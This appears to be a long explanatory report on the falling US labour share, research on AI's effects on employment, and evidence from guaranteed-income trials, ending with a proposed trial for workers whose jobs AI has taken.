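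Tax law also affects the measured labour share, because some business owners can choose whether to report their earnings as pay or as profit. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimate that this relabelling explains 1.6 percentage points of the fall in the corporate labour share. Michael Elsby and colleagues attribute about a third of the decline in the official series to the way the bureau estimates the pay of the self-employed.

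Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, makes another correction in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). He leaves out sales taxes and tariffs, which are included in the prices customers pay but go to the government, not to workers or owners. By his measure, the labour share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and has not fallen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

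Suppose businesses produce $100 of goods, and workers get $54, owners $37 and the government $9 in these taxes. The official labour share is 54% and Prakken's is 59.3%. If new tariffs add $1 to prices, the official share falls to 53.5%, though workers and owners receive the same amounts as before.

Prakken's data end in the first quarter of 2026, and labour's official share has since dropped by more than a percentage point. Over the year to the third quarter, American nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7%, while their labour cost per unit fell 0.8%. Tariffs alone would not produce that pattern, so at least part of the latest drop is probably a real shift of income to owners. But if Prakken is right, labour's entire eight-point loss came before ChatGPT was released.

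### Other countries

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that the labour share trended downwards in 42 of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data. The global share fell by about five percentage points after 1975.

Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton dispute this. Other countries' corporate accounts include much more housing and self-employment than American ones. After adjusting for these differences, they found the labour share had fallen in the United States but stayed stable in other major advanced economies. Karabarbounis later updated his work, and the abstract reprinted in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026) reports a continuing decline in the labour share in the United States, other countries and various industries.

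The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour's share of world income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points in 20 years. The official American share fell by several times as much. Computers and robots became cheaper everywhere, so they alone cannot explain the larger American fall. American policy on unions and competition, or the way American statisticians measure the share, must account for some of the difference.

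### Competing explanations

Karabarbounis and Neiman conclude that cheaper capital goods explain about half of the global decline in the labour share. The price of equipment, above all computers, has fallen relative to the price of consumer goods, and they found that the labour share fell more in countries where this relative price fell faster. Their explanation holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. They estimate it at about 1.25, but most other estimates are not above 1.

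Automation can lower the labour share whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo found more displacement in industries with more routine work and more robots.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) attributes the fall in labour's share of income to the growth of dominant companies. Suppose a large retail chain pays out 50% of the value it adds in wages, while small shops pay out 70%. If each group has half the market, the industry's labour share is 60%. If the chain's part grows to three-quarters, the share drops to 55%, although every firm pays out the same fraction as before. In American census data from 1982 to 2012, most of the fall came from sales moving between firms, and the fall was larger in industries where a few firms had gained market share. The data do not settle whether the leading firms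 grew because they were more efficient or because they could keep rivals out, as in Krugman's "robber barons" explanation.

Elsby and colleagues favour globalisation as the explanation for the falling labour share. When an American manufacturer moves assembly abroad but keeps design and marketing at home, it sends away the work that paid out most of its income in wages. The labour share fell more in industries facing more competition from imports, and they calculate that imports could explain about 85% of the fall in the share of income going to payrolls over 25 years.

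Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, emphasise weaker unions and tougher shareholders. Around a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, compared with about 6% by the time of the paper. Stansbury and Summers estimate that the extra pay workers got by bargaining for a share of profits fell from 12% to 6% of nonfinancial corporations' output after depreciation. They think this could account for the whole fall in those companies' labour share.

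Robert Lawrence, a Harvard economist, attributes the fall in labour's share of US income to technology but rejects the idea that robots took workers' income. Equitable Growth's *Is technological change key in the decline of U.S. labor share* summarises his 2015 paper, which argues that technology has mostly made workers more productive and the amount of capital has not kept pace. Suppose new software lets each baker prepare twice as much dough. Ovens become the bottleneck, so their owners can charge more for them, while bakers' labour becomes plentiful. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.8 and labour's share starts at 60%, doubling the effective number of workers with the same capital lowers that share to about 56%.

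If too little capital is the problem, as Lawrence argues, more investment would raise the labour share, and heavy taxes on profits could lower it further if they discouraged investment. But output per hour grew only 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019, which is slow for a period when technology was supposedly multiplying what each worker could do.

### Why the explanations add up to too much

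The main estimates explain the fall several times over.

| Explanation | Fall it covers | Part it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper capital goods | Corporations worldwide | About half |
| Imports and offshoring | US payrolls over 25 years | About 85% |
| Less power to bargain | US nonfinancial corporations since the 1980s | All |
| Estimating self-employed people's pay | Official US series | About a third |

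The percentages add up to about 270% of the fall in labor's share of income. They cover different countries and periods, so they can't strictly be added, but even allowing for that, together they explain more than the whole fall. Grossman and Oberfield reach the same conclusion about a literature of thousands of papers, and say economists still do not know why the share fell.

Researchers disagree about what has reduced labour's share of income, partly because the causes overlap. An online retailer might run its warehouses with robots, sell imported goods, dominate its market and employ no union members. If it takes business from unionised shops, researchers could attribute the resulting fall in the labour share to automation, trade, market concentration or the decline of unions.

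Another reason is that most studies compare industries, regions or firms with one another. If the labour share falls five points more in industries that automate than in those that don't, that does not necessarily mean automation lowered the national share by five points. Workers who left the automating industries may have moved to restaurants and care homes, where most income goes to wages. Grossman and Oberfield add that journals may favour studies of forces that lowered the share over studies of forces that raised it.

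They also judged in 2021 that stabilising forces in the economy made a continuing fall unlikely. At the time, the official series had been roughly level for a decade. It has since fallen to new lows, which counts against their forecast, though tariffs and relabelled income may account for some of the drop.

Better evidence could separate the explanations, because each predicts something that the others do not.

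| If the main cause is... | The data should show... |
|---|---|
| Automation | The share falling inside firms that adopt the machines, while their output per worker rises |
| Cheaper equipment | The share falling most where equipment prices fall fastest, in every rich country |
| Dominant firms | A steady share at the typical firm, while sales move to firms with low shares |
| Imports and offshoring | A fall concentrated in industries that buy or compete with more imports |
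| Weaker unions | A fall where unions have shrunk, without extra investment or output per worker |
| Lawrence's shortage of capital | The share recovering when investment speeds up |

The evidence since the pandemic is mixed. The New York Fed (2026) found that shifts between parts of the economy contributed about as much to the latest fall as to earlier ones. That suggests an old trend is continuing, with little sign of a new cause such as AI. But output per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, as one would expect if firms were producing more without hiring. In manufacturing, where most robots are, output per hour has risen only 0.3% a year since late 2019.

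Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that most of these productivity gains predate the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). He credits a decade of ordinary automation, tighter control of costs and heavy investment.

Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, reports that growth in total factor productivity, the output growth not explained by extra capital and labour, slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. Output per worker was rising mainly because firms were buying more capital, including AI equipment, not because they had become much more efficient. This fits Krugman's worry about data centres.

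Lawrence's account fits the evidence poorly, because the labour share has kept falling despite enormous investment in AI. His supporters could answer that the money has gone into data centres rather than the equipment most workers use.

### What industrial robots did to jobs

The best-known study of how machines affect jobs is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which covers industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and pack. It followed the 722 commuting zones that make up the mainland United States, areas within which people live and work, from 1990 to 2007.

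They first estimated each zone's exposure to robots. For every industry, they multiplied the rise in robots per thousand workers by the industry's share of the zone's jobs, then added up the results. If carmakers employ a tenth of a zone's workers and add 30 robots per thousand workers, carmaking contributes 3 to the zone's exposure. A zone where most people work in offices has an exposure close to zero.

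An American industry might buy robots because its sales were growing or its workers were scarce, and either would distort the comparison. To isolate the effect of better technology, Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots in the same industries in five European countries, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs in a commuting zone by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77%, compared with unexposed zones. The estimated national effects were smaller, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%, because cheaper goods made by robots also benefited other parts of the country. The country added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the losses came to roughly 400,000 jobs, compared with about 146 million Americans working in 2007.

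The local figures come directly from comparing zones, but the national ones depend on a model of trade between zones. The study is good evidence that displaced workers did not quickly find equally good jobs nearby, but weaker evidence about the national labour share, because the numbers involved were small.

Germany had many more robots per worker than America, but its experience was different. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment there, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Most factory workers stayed with their employers, often in a different job. The losses fell on young people whom the factories would otherwise have hired. Unions and works councils may explain some of the contrast with America.

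### Young workers and AI

Something similar may be happening with AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of people. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared workers of different ages.

From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to employment in the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, with little sign of losses where people used it to help with their own work. Pay hardly changed.

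The obvious objection is that interest rates were also rising quickly in late 2022. Technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law had made it more expensive to employ software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed this by comparing workers at the same firm in the same month. The comparison removes the effect of higher interest rates if they lead a company to hire fewer people of every kind, but not the effect of a company cutting its junior programmers in particular because it had hired too many.

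Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified firms that had advertised for people to build AI into the business. From early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell relative to that at other firms, mostly because they hired fewer juniors. These firms may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

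Other studies found little change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their earnings and hours. Users said that AI saved them about 3% of their time. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster after ChatGPT than in the early years of the internet.

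These results can all be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a 13% fall in their employment would barely show in national totals. Danish employers may also respond to AI differently from American ones. If high interest rates and overhiring caused the weak hiring of juniors in exposed jobs, it should recover when rates fall. If AI is the cause, hiring should stay weak and then weaken in other occupations as AI becomes able to do their work.

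### When AI helps workers

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl reviewed the evidence in 2026 and wrote that it "does not suggest AI is leading to a large-scale replacement of workers" (quoted in *Maybe AI is Not Such a Big Job Killer*, 2026). They see AI as a tool that makes workers more productive and spreads experts' knowledge to people with less skill. They argue that a UBI would make sense, and training would be largely futile, if AI replaced most workers. But if AI helps workers, they think governments should teach people to use it and train more people for occupations that are short of skilled staff.

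There is good evidence that AI can help less skilled workers. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at one company and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15%, and by about 30% among less experienced agents.

But a tool that helps every worker can still reduce the number of workers. If 100 new agents each solve 30% more problems, 77 of them can handle the old workload. The company will keep all 100 only if customers bring more problems or cheaper support wins it more customers. Evidence that AI improves the work of employed people therefore doesn't show how many people will be employed. Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion holds only if employment grows in occupations where AI raises output per worker.

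### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025 employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million announced cuts, or under 5%. American employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the AI cuts were about 0.3% of a typical year's layoffs and dismissals.

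Counts of job cuts attributed to AI can overstate how many workers it has replaced. A chief executive who has hired too many people, or lost customers, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. A company may also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI caused the cuts but isn't doing the work of the people who lost their jobs.

Layoff counts can also be far too low, because a firm that stops replacing people who leave has nothing to announce. The Swedish payments company Klarna cut its workforce from about 5,500 to 3,400 in two years, mostly by not replacing leavers, and its chief executive credited AI. In 2025 he said the company had cut customer service costs too far and would recruit people again. A count of layoffs would have missed most of the reduction and all of the reversal. Payroll records, like those Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, avoid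 both problems.

### The labour market in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones. Unemployment still fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. One economist took this as a sign that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one.

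The workforce can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement and lower immigration. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would be a better guide than the unemployment rate, because it does not improve when people stop looking for work, and few people that age are students or pensioners.

Most workers are not getting much richer. Average hourly wages rose 3% over the year, while prices rose 3.7%. A broader Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which includes benefits and bonuses, rose 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, revised down from a first estimate of 1.0%. Output per hour rose 2.4%, well ahead of pay.

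Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had so far been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" (IANS, 2026). He also warned of serious short-term disruption and said labour's share of income could fall if a few AI companies took most of the returns.

### The gap between what AI can do and what it has done

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel prize winners, signed a four-sentence statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). They said it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and that the risks included large-scale job losses. They asked leaders to steer AI so that it complements people.

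The statement is evidence of what well-informed people think is possible, though some signatories work for companies that sell AI. It does not say that mass job losses have begun or are certain, and it does not endorse a guaranteed income. An economist can accept the studies that found small effects and still sign it, because those studies describe the past.

AI systems can improve so quickly that studies of their past effects become a poor guide. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects in fields such as design, video and data analysis, which had taken professionals about 29 hours each on average. The best AI agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. The studies of Danish and American workers therefore measured the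 effects of systems that would have failed nearly all of these projects.

A rise of this size can change an employer's decision abruptly. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $100. If the attempt fails, the employer hires the freelancer.

| AI success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Cheaper than the freelancer? |
|---|---|---|
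| 2.5% | $705 | No |
| 20% | $600 | Same |
| 41.3% | $472 | Yes |

At a 2.5% success rate, the customer ignores AI and the freelancer loses no work, and this stays true until the rate reaches 20%. At 41.3%, the freelancer gets only 59 of every 100 projects, and her work recovers only if lower prices lead customers to order about 70% more projects. So demand could drop suddenly soon after a long period of small measured effects.

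The index leaves out much of what makes freelancers worth hiring, including dealing with clients and revising the work when clients change their minds. Companies also take time to reorganise around new tools, and customers who cannot judge the result may not trust the AI. These are reasons to expect employment to lag behind the test scores, but they do not show for how long.

Freelance marketplaces are useful for testing this because they record each project, its price and who did it. If AI is replacing freelancers in the kinds of work the index covers, the number of finished projects should rise while freelancers' total earnings fall. If AI mainly helps them, both the number of projects and earnings per freelancer should rise, and newcomers should still be able to get their first job.

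## What people do when they are given cash without conditions

If AI took most of a freelancer's projects, a monthly payment could replace some of her lost income. Researchers know a good deal about how people use such payments because governments and charities have been testing them since 1968. More than 250 pilots have run in the United States in the past decade, according to *Right on Time* (2026), a report by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for these payments.

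The largest recent American trial grew out of worry about automation. Sam Altman offered to fund it in 2016, writing that the country would probably need some kind of national payment as technology eliminated some people's jobs and created huge wealth for others, according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). He wanted to know whether people with a regular cheque would play video games or create new things. The non-profit OpenResearch studied the results.

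In most trials, researchers choose recipients by lottery and follow a control group of people who missed out. Since chance alone decides who is in each group, a large difference between them later is probably due to the money. Alaska has no such control group because nearly every resident gets the oil dividend, so economists compare Alaska with other states.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | Comparison |
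|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax experiments, 1968–82 | Low-income families | A floor that shrank as earnings rose | Mostly 3 or 5 years | Similar families |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Almost all residents | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | Permanent | A mix of other states |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month | 2 years | Others on the same benefit |
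| Kenya, since 2018 | Adults in 195 villages | About $22 a month, or about $500 at once | 2 or 12 years for the monthly payments | 100 other villages |
| OpenResearch, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 people on $50 a month |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 1,580 people |
| Alameda, California, 2023–25 | 150 low-income applicants | $1,000 a month | 2 years | A control group |

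### Effects on work

The negative income tax experiments covered nearly 9,000 families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rural Iowa and North Carolina, Gary in Indiana, and Seattle and Denver. Philip Robins compared the results in 1985 and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. Some of the measured fall came from families hiding earnings, which they had a reason to do because their payments shrank as they earned more. Official records in Gary showed that recipients there had done so.

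David Price and Jae Song (2018) traced the Seattle and Denver families four decades later. After the experiment ended, adults who had received the payments earned an average of $1,800 a year less than adults in the control group. Most of the gap came between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests earlier retirement. The recipients' children fared no better or worse than the control group's.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drop in work in the OpenResearch trial. The payments raised participants' average household income, which was about $29,900 in 2019, by 40%. According to the January 2026 revision, recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group, or about 1.7 fewer full-time weeks a year. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group, which had an employment rate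 of 63%. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less.

The figure for jobs combines two sources that give different results. Recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job according to surveys, and 6.6 points less likely according to employers' reports to state agencies. Those reports leave out some contract and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients were moving into it.

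Recipients used the time they gained mostly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement across 35 measures of job quality, although supporters of a guaranteed income hope it will let people hold out for better jobs. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower on average, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely than the control group to apply for jobs, but they sent fewer applications each, perhaps because they were choosier or in less of a hurry.

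These results are evidence against the idea that cash leads to better jobs by giving people time to search. They provide little evidence about whether employers would improve jobs if every worker could afford to refuse one, because a thousand recipients spread over 19 counties have no effect on what employers must offer.

Recipients became more interested in running a business but did not start significantly more businesses. Those they did start were small, such as printing T-shirts or buying a vending machine for an apartment block. Recipients in their twenties may have studied more, but the data are too noisy to be sure. Across the whole trial, the number of degrees earned did not rise significantly.

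Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) estimated what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend by combining data from states where employment had followed a similar path before 1982. The share of Alaskans with a job was almost the same as in this estimate, and the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher. They suggest that some people wanted to work less, but that recipients' spending created local jobs that made up for it.

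The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) found a similar pattern on a small scale. Recipients worked about as many hours on average as the control group, but fewer worked full-time and more worked part-time.

Finland's payment was the same size as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, so it gave people no extra money unless they found work, in which case they kept the whole payment. This cut the share of a full-time wage lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points, yet in the first year recipients worked no more than the control group. In the second year they worked about six days more. But the government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people in early 2018, so nobody can tell how much of the difference the payment caused.

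In Germany, recipients neither left their jobs nor cut their hours significantly, according to WU Vienna, the university of one of the researchers. But the trial had only 107 recipients. The margin of error would be almost four hours a week either way if their hours varied as much as Americans' did in the OpenResearch trial, and about two if they varied half as much. The German trial could therefore easily have missed a cut of 1.3 hours a week.

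Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reported the first results of the Kenyan trial, which the charity GiveDirectly runs. After about two years, people in the villages that received money worked no less in total than people elsewhere, but they spent less time working for wages and more time on their own businesses.

### Spending, health and happiness

In surveys, OpenResearch recipients reported spending $284 a month more than the control group. About $133 went on everyday goods and services such as food, phone bills and petrol, and $44 on education, health care and children. The rest went on housing, furniture, cars, and gifts or loans to family and others. The extra spending and the fall in earnings together account for a little over half of the money recipients were given. Vivalt and colleagues think recipients spent most of the remainder too, because people usually under-report spending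 in surveys and recipients had saved very little.

German recipients saved more than a third of their payments. They were better off when they applied than the OpenResearch households, many of which were poor and more than half of which had children. The German trial took people who lived alone and had a monthly income after tax of between €1,100 and €2,600.

In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), New York Times reporter Eli Tan describes a year he spent following people in San Francisco Bay Area pilots that paid about $1,300 a month, some of it from Google. One mother in Santa Cruz, a community college student, took in her own mother and sister after her grandfather died. Others ate out and ordered whatever they wanted, or took their children to a birthday party at an amusement park. Tan thinks such things made all the difference to these people that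 year, though they barely show up in economic data. His account includes no measured effects on work or health, and he had no control group.

Other Bay Area projects should produce some data. J-PAL's *BAE Incubator partner series, part five* describes three research projects on cash and homelessness that Google's charitable arm funded. Santa Clara County is running four pilots, each paying $1,200 a month for two years, according to San José Spotlight.

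Health improved less than many supporters had hoped. OpenResearch recipients reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these gains were gone by the second. They were also happier at first, but that faded too. Their physical health did not improve, and the researchers could rule out even small gains. Recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability, possibly because they saw doctors more often, but this difference was no longer significant by the end of the trial. Parents spent more on their children, whose education did not improve substantially.

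The German trial had a better result. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, a summary of the trial by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, reports that recipients' mental health and well-being improved and stayed better for all three years. In Finland, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. But fewer than a quarter of the people contacted for the phone survey answered, and recipients were more likely to do so, so the gap may partly reflect who answered.

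A study that followed children for longer found bigger benefits. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began sharing casino profits with its members. Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) found that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households added about a year to their children's schooling by the age of 21. A three-year trial would miss an effect like this if it appeared only after the children had grown up.

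Studies of cash payments measure so many outcomes that people on either side can find a result they like. *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report* (Landry, 2024) describes conflicting headlines about the same findings. One said that the cash left poor people worse off, and another that the results further proved its "critical role in supporting families". The Inclusive Economy Lab, a research centre at the University of Chicago, warns that advocates often highlight the more exciting findings. It advises policymakers to also read the pilots that found no effect.

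### Why the results differ

Small payments have little effect on people's work. A city programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid about $400 a month for ten months, and Baby's First Years, a trial for low-income mothers, paid $333 a month. Neither had a significant effect on employment. Alaska's dividend is even smaller for a person living alone, although a family of five gets five dividends. OpenResearch's larger payments were enough for some people to give up a job or delay finding one.

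Temporary payments may change behaviour less than permanent ones, because somebody who expects her cheques to stop in three years has good reason to keep her job. But a temporary negative income tax could also change behaviour more than a permanent one. While it lasts, an hour of work brings in less than usual, so it is a good time to take unpaid leave or study and return to work when the scheme ends.

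The evidence mostly suggests that people cut back on work more when payments are guaranteed for longer. In Seattle and Denver, families with a five-year guarantee reduced their work more than those with three years. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients stepped up their job search as the final payment approached. Mikhail Golosov, Magne Mogstad and colleagues (2024) studied American lottery winners, whose money need not run out, and found that households earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. The figure in the OpenResearch trial was 28 cents, though lottery winners had higher incomes and could save far more.

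The OpenResearch trial may be a better guide to a lasting payment than its three-year limit suggests. If recipients had treated the money as a short windfall, standard theory predicts they would have saved about 90% of it and increased their spending by about $95 a month. They spent nearly all of it as it arrived, as people might with a permanent income.

Kenya's trial is the best test of whether permanence matters because it compares payments promised for different lengths of time within one country. Villages promised monthly payments for 12 years started more businesses than villages promised the same payments for two years. Giving people a large sum at once also led to more new businesses than two years of monthly payments. A person can buy a cow or stock a shop with $500, but can hardly do so with $22 a month unless she knows the money will keep coming.

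Trials also differ in whom they include. OpenResearch took nobody over 40, and it left out people on disability benefits so that they wouldn't lose those benefits. Within the trial, people in their twenties, people without degrees and people with incomes above the poverty line seemed to cut their work more than others. Finland's trial included only people without jobs. More than two million people applied for the German trial, according to DW, and people who apply for a basic income may be unusually keen on the idea. In the Bay Area, at least 10,000 people received some cash between 2019 and 2025, but the pilots chose them by income, housing and family circumstances, according to an article on the Economic Security Project's site, and none tested a payment to everyone.

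Nobody in these trials paid higher taxes to fund the payments. OpenResearch's payments were tax-free and funded by private donors through non-profit groups. Vivalt and colleagues therefore measured only how people respond to having more money. A national scheme would also take money from people through taxes, and if it taxed earnings, people would keep less of their pay for each extra hour of work.

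### What small trials leave out

Kearney and Mogstad doubt that pilots can show what a national UBI would do, because the payments are usually temporary, reach few people and come without the taxes that would pay for them. In 2019, Hoynes and Rothstein likewise expected the pilots then under way to do little to settle the main questions.

Vivalt and colleagues also say that their results leave out the effects a scheme could have once everyone received it, such as changes in prices. Millions of recipients looking for better flats might push up rents in a way that a thousand do not. In Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households, totalling over 15% of the local economy's annual output. Prices rose by only about 0.1%, and households that got nothing also became better off. But rural Kenya had idle workers and equipment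 that could meet the extra demand, while cities short of housing can't expand supply nearly as quickly.

Wages may rise if many people can refuse a bad job at once, or fall if employers take the payment into account when they set pay. Social norms may also change, as people may find it easier to stay at home when their neighbours do. In the 1970s everyone in Dauphin, a small town in Manitoba, Canada, could claim a guaranteed income if their earnings were low. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner (2017) found that participation in work there fell by about 11 percentage points, and attributed nearly 30% of that fall to living in a town where everybody could claim. The economist Evelyn Forget found that hospital stays in the town fell by 8.5% compared with similar places, which is some evidence that a whole-town payment improves health.

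A trial can't test political support either. Ontario's new government cancelled its pilot in 2018, long before the three years were up.

Some lessons do carry over. The best supported is that most recipients buy ordinary things, as they did in the American trials, rather than waste the money. The evidence that people given cash take somewhat longer to find work and do not end up in better jobs also seems useful. The results on health are mixed, which is a reason not to promise lasting improvements.

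These findings may not apply to someone who has just lost her job. OpenResearch recipients got $1,000 a month on top of their existing income. For a software tester who lost a job paying $60,000 a year, the same payment would replace a fifth of her pay, and she would probably spend it on rent rather than on anything new. It might also benefit her health in a way the trials could not detect, because protecting someone from a fall in income is different from giving her more than she is used to.

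### When there are too few jobs

The trials measure whether people want to work less, but automation may lead firms to want fewer workers. Suppose 100 people in a town want jobs, and a guaranteed income leads four of them to stop looking. If there are 100 jobs, employment falls to 96. But if software has left only 80 jobs, employment stays at 80 and the town's output is unchanged. The number of people looking without success falls from 20 to 16.

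Porter and Marinescu both accept this reply to the worry that cash discourages work, and evidence on unemployment insurance supports it. Kory Kroft and Matthew Notowidigdo (2016) found that generous benefits prolong Americans' unemployment less when unemployment is high. The OpenResearch results are consistent with this. American unemployment was 6.7% when the payments began in November 2020 and below 4% for most of 2023, and recipients cut their work more in the later years, when jobs were plentiful. Vivalt and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that people may have gradually lost touch with the labour market, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

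The reply is weaker if wages adjust. If pay fell until all 100 people could find work, the four who stopped working would reduce output, but by less than they do now because their work would be worth less. Working an hour and a third less each week costs about $1,400 a year at $20 an hour but only about $140 at $2.

It also assumes that workers are interchangeable. If AI reduces the need for office workers while hospitals are short of nurses, a payment that leads nurses to cut their hours does harm. And as long as American unemployment is low, the objection that payments discourage work still applies to one that begins now.

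Dynan and colleagues expect little demand for changes in taxes and spending if AI raises most people's incomes and many choose to take part of the gain as free time. Total hours of work would fall in that case, but they would also fall in a jobs crisis, so the total alone can't show whether people need help. Researchers also have to find out whether the people working less wanted to work more.

### A trial for people whose jobs AI has taken

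To test a guaranteed income as a response to automation, researchers could use unemployment insurance claims to find people who recently lost jobs that AI can do, such as customer support or routine programming. A randomly chosen group would receive an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years or more, and a control group would receive the usual unemployment benefits. A third group could get wage insurance at the same average cost, and a fourth could be offered public jobs. Researchers who also worked on the German cash trial have already evaluated a job guarantee in the Austrian town of Marienthal, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026).

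The researchers should run the same lottery among people who lost jobs in occupations that AI barely affects. If the reply about scarce jobs is right, cash should reduce work less among people from the exposed occupations, because fewer of them would find jobs even without the cash. If cash delays the return to work equally in both groups, that would be evidence against the reply. The trial would also need to include people who have never had a job, such as new computing graduates.

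A trial would need roughly 2,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a four-percentage-point difference in employment. Paying one such group for three years would cost about $86 million. Researchers could measure effects on local rents and wages by paying everyone in some towns where a large employer had closed and nobody in similar towns. No trial of this size could include the national taxes that would pay for a permanent scheme.

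In March 2026 the AI Dividend, a small programme run by two American non-profit groups, began sending $1,000 a month to between 25 and 50 people who had lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* reported the launch. The organisers started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for a year, and hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026 by pressing AI companies to contribute, according to an article quoted by BIEN (2026). BIEN added that the scheme does not meet its definition of a basic income.

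The AI Dividend also offers training and collects data on how the money helps, according to Moneywise. *Tech Organizers Are Piloting a Basic Income Program for AI Job Losses* (2026) reported that by May the programme was working with hundreds of laid-off workers, including about 270 from the software company Oracle. One organiser said many of them had spent years on old code and had not learned newer tools. The article also quoted Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who would rather expand unemployment insurance because he doubts that any government could afford monthly payments to a large part of the population.

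The programme helps people who need it, but it can't test the case for a guaranteed income. Press accounts describe no control group. Even with a control group, the margin of error on the share who found work would be about 20 percentage points, because there are only 50 recipients. Researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the cash from that of the training that comes with it.

Researchers may learn sooner from people who have already been in a trial. In *Supplemental Analysis Plan for Post-Transfer Outcomes*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues set out how they will study OpenResearch participants now that the payments have ended. Most participants agreed to let the researchers use their official records, which could show whether three years of cash left people in occupations exposed to AI better or worse prepared for it. Another randomised study, publicised by the UBI piloters network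 (2026), examines whether recipients' financial gains last 18 months after the payments stop.

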